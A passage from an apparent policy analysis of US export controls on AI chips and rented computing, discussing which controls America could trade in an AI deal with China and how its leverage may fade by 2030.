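Still, America has traded a control before. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. It suspended the change for a year from 10 November, as part of a truce in which China suspended new limits on its exports of rare earths (Federal Register, 2025). The exchange shows that both governments will bargain over controls, but also that China has threats of its own. America used its concession to get minerals rather than limits on AI.

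### Whether controls can do both jobs

The safest controls for America to relax in a deal with China are probably those on rented computing. Chips sold to China would stay there if the deal collapsed, making a new race more dangerous, but America could cut off access to a rented cluster the same day. The operator could also monitor how Chinese customers used the cluster, which would provide some of the inspection a deal needs. Chinese developers want this computing, and Moonshot expects much longer gaps between models without it. Offering more H200s would achieve less while Beijing is turning them away.

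America could then keep its controls on chipmaking equipment to protect its lead for longer. This is the most plausible way to use controls both as a lasting advantage and as a bargaining chip, because different controls would serve each purpose. But Salib and Goldstein think China would reject any deal that kept it second, which is what a permanent ban on equipment is meant to do. If they are right, America would also have to say when the ban would end, perhaps when both countries reached an agreed ceiling.

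The offer would also lose value over time. If China's own chip production grows quickly, America will have less to threaten or promise by 2030. Rhodium Group expects America to switch between deals and strict enforcement, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes among Trump's advisers will stop it from committing to either. That would use America's remaining leverage poorly, because Beijing would have no reason to think that accepting limits on AI would get it more chips.
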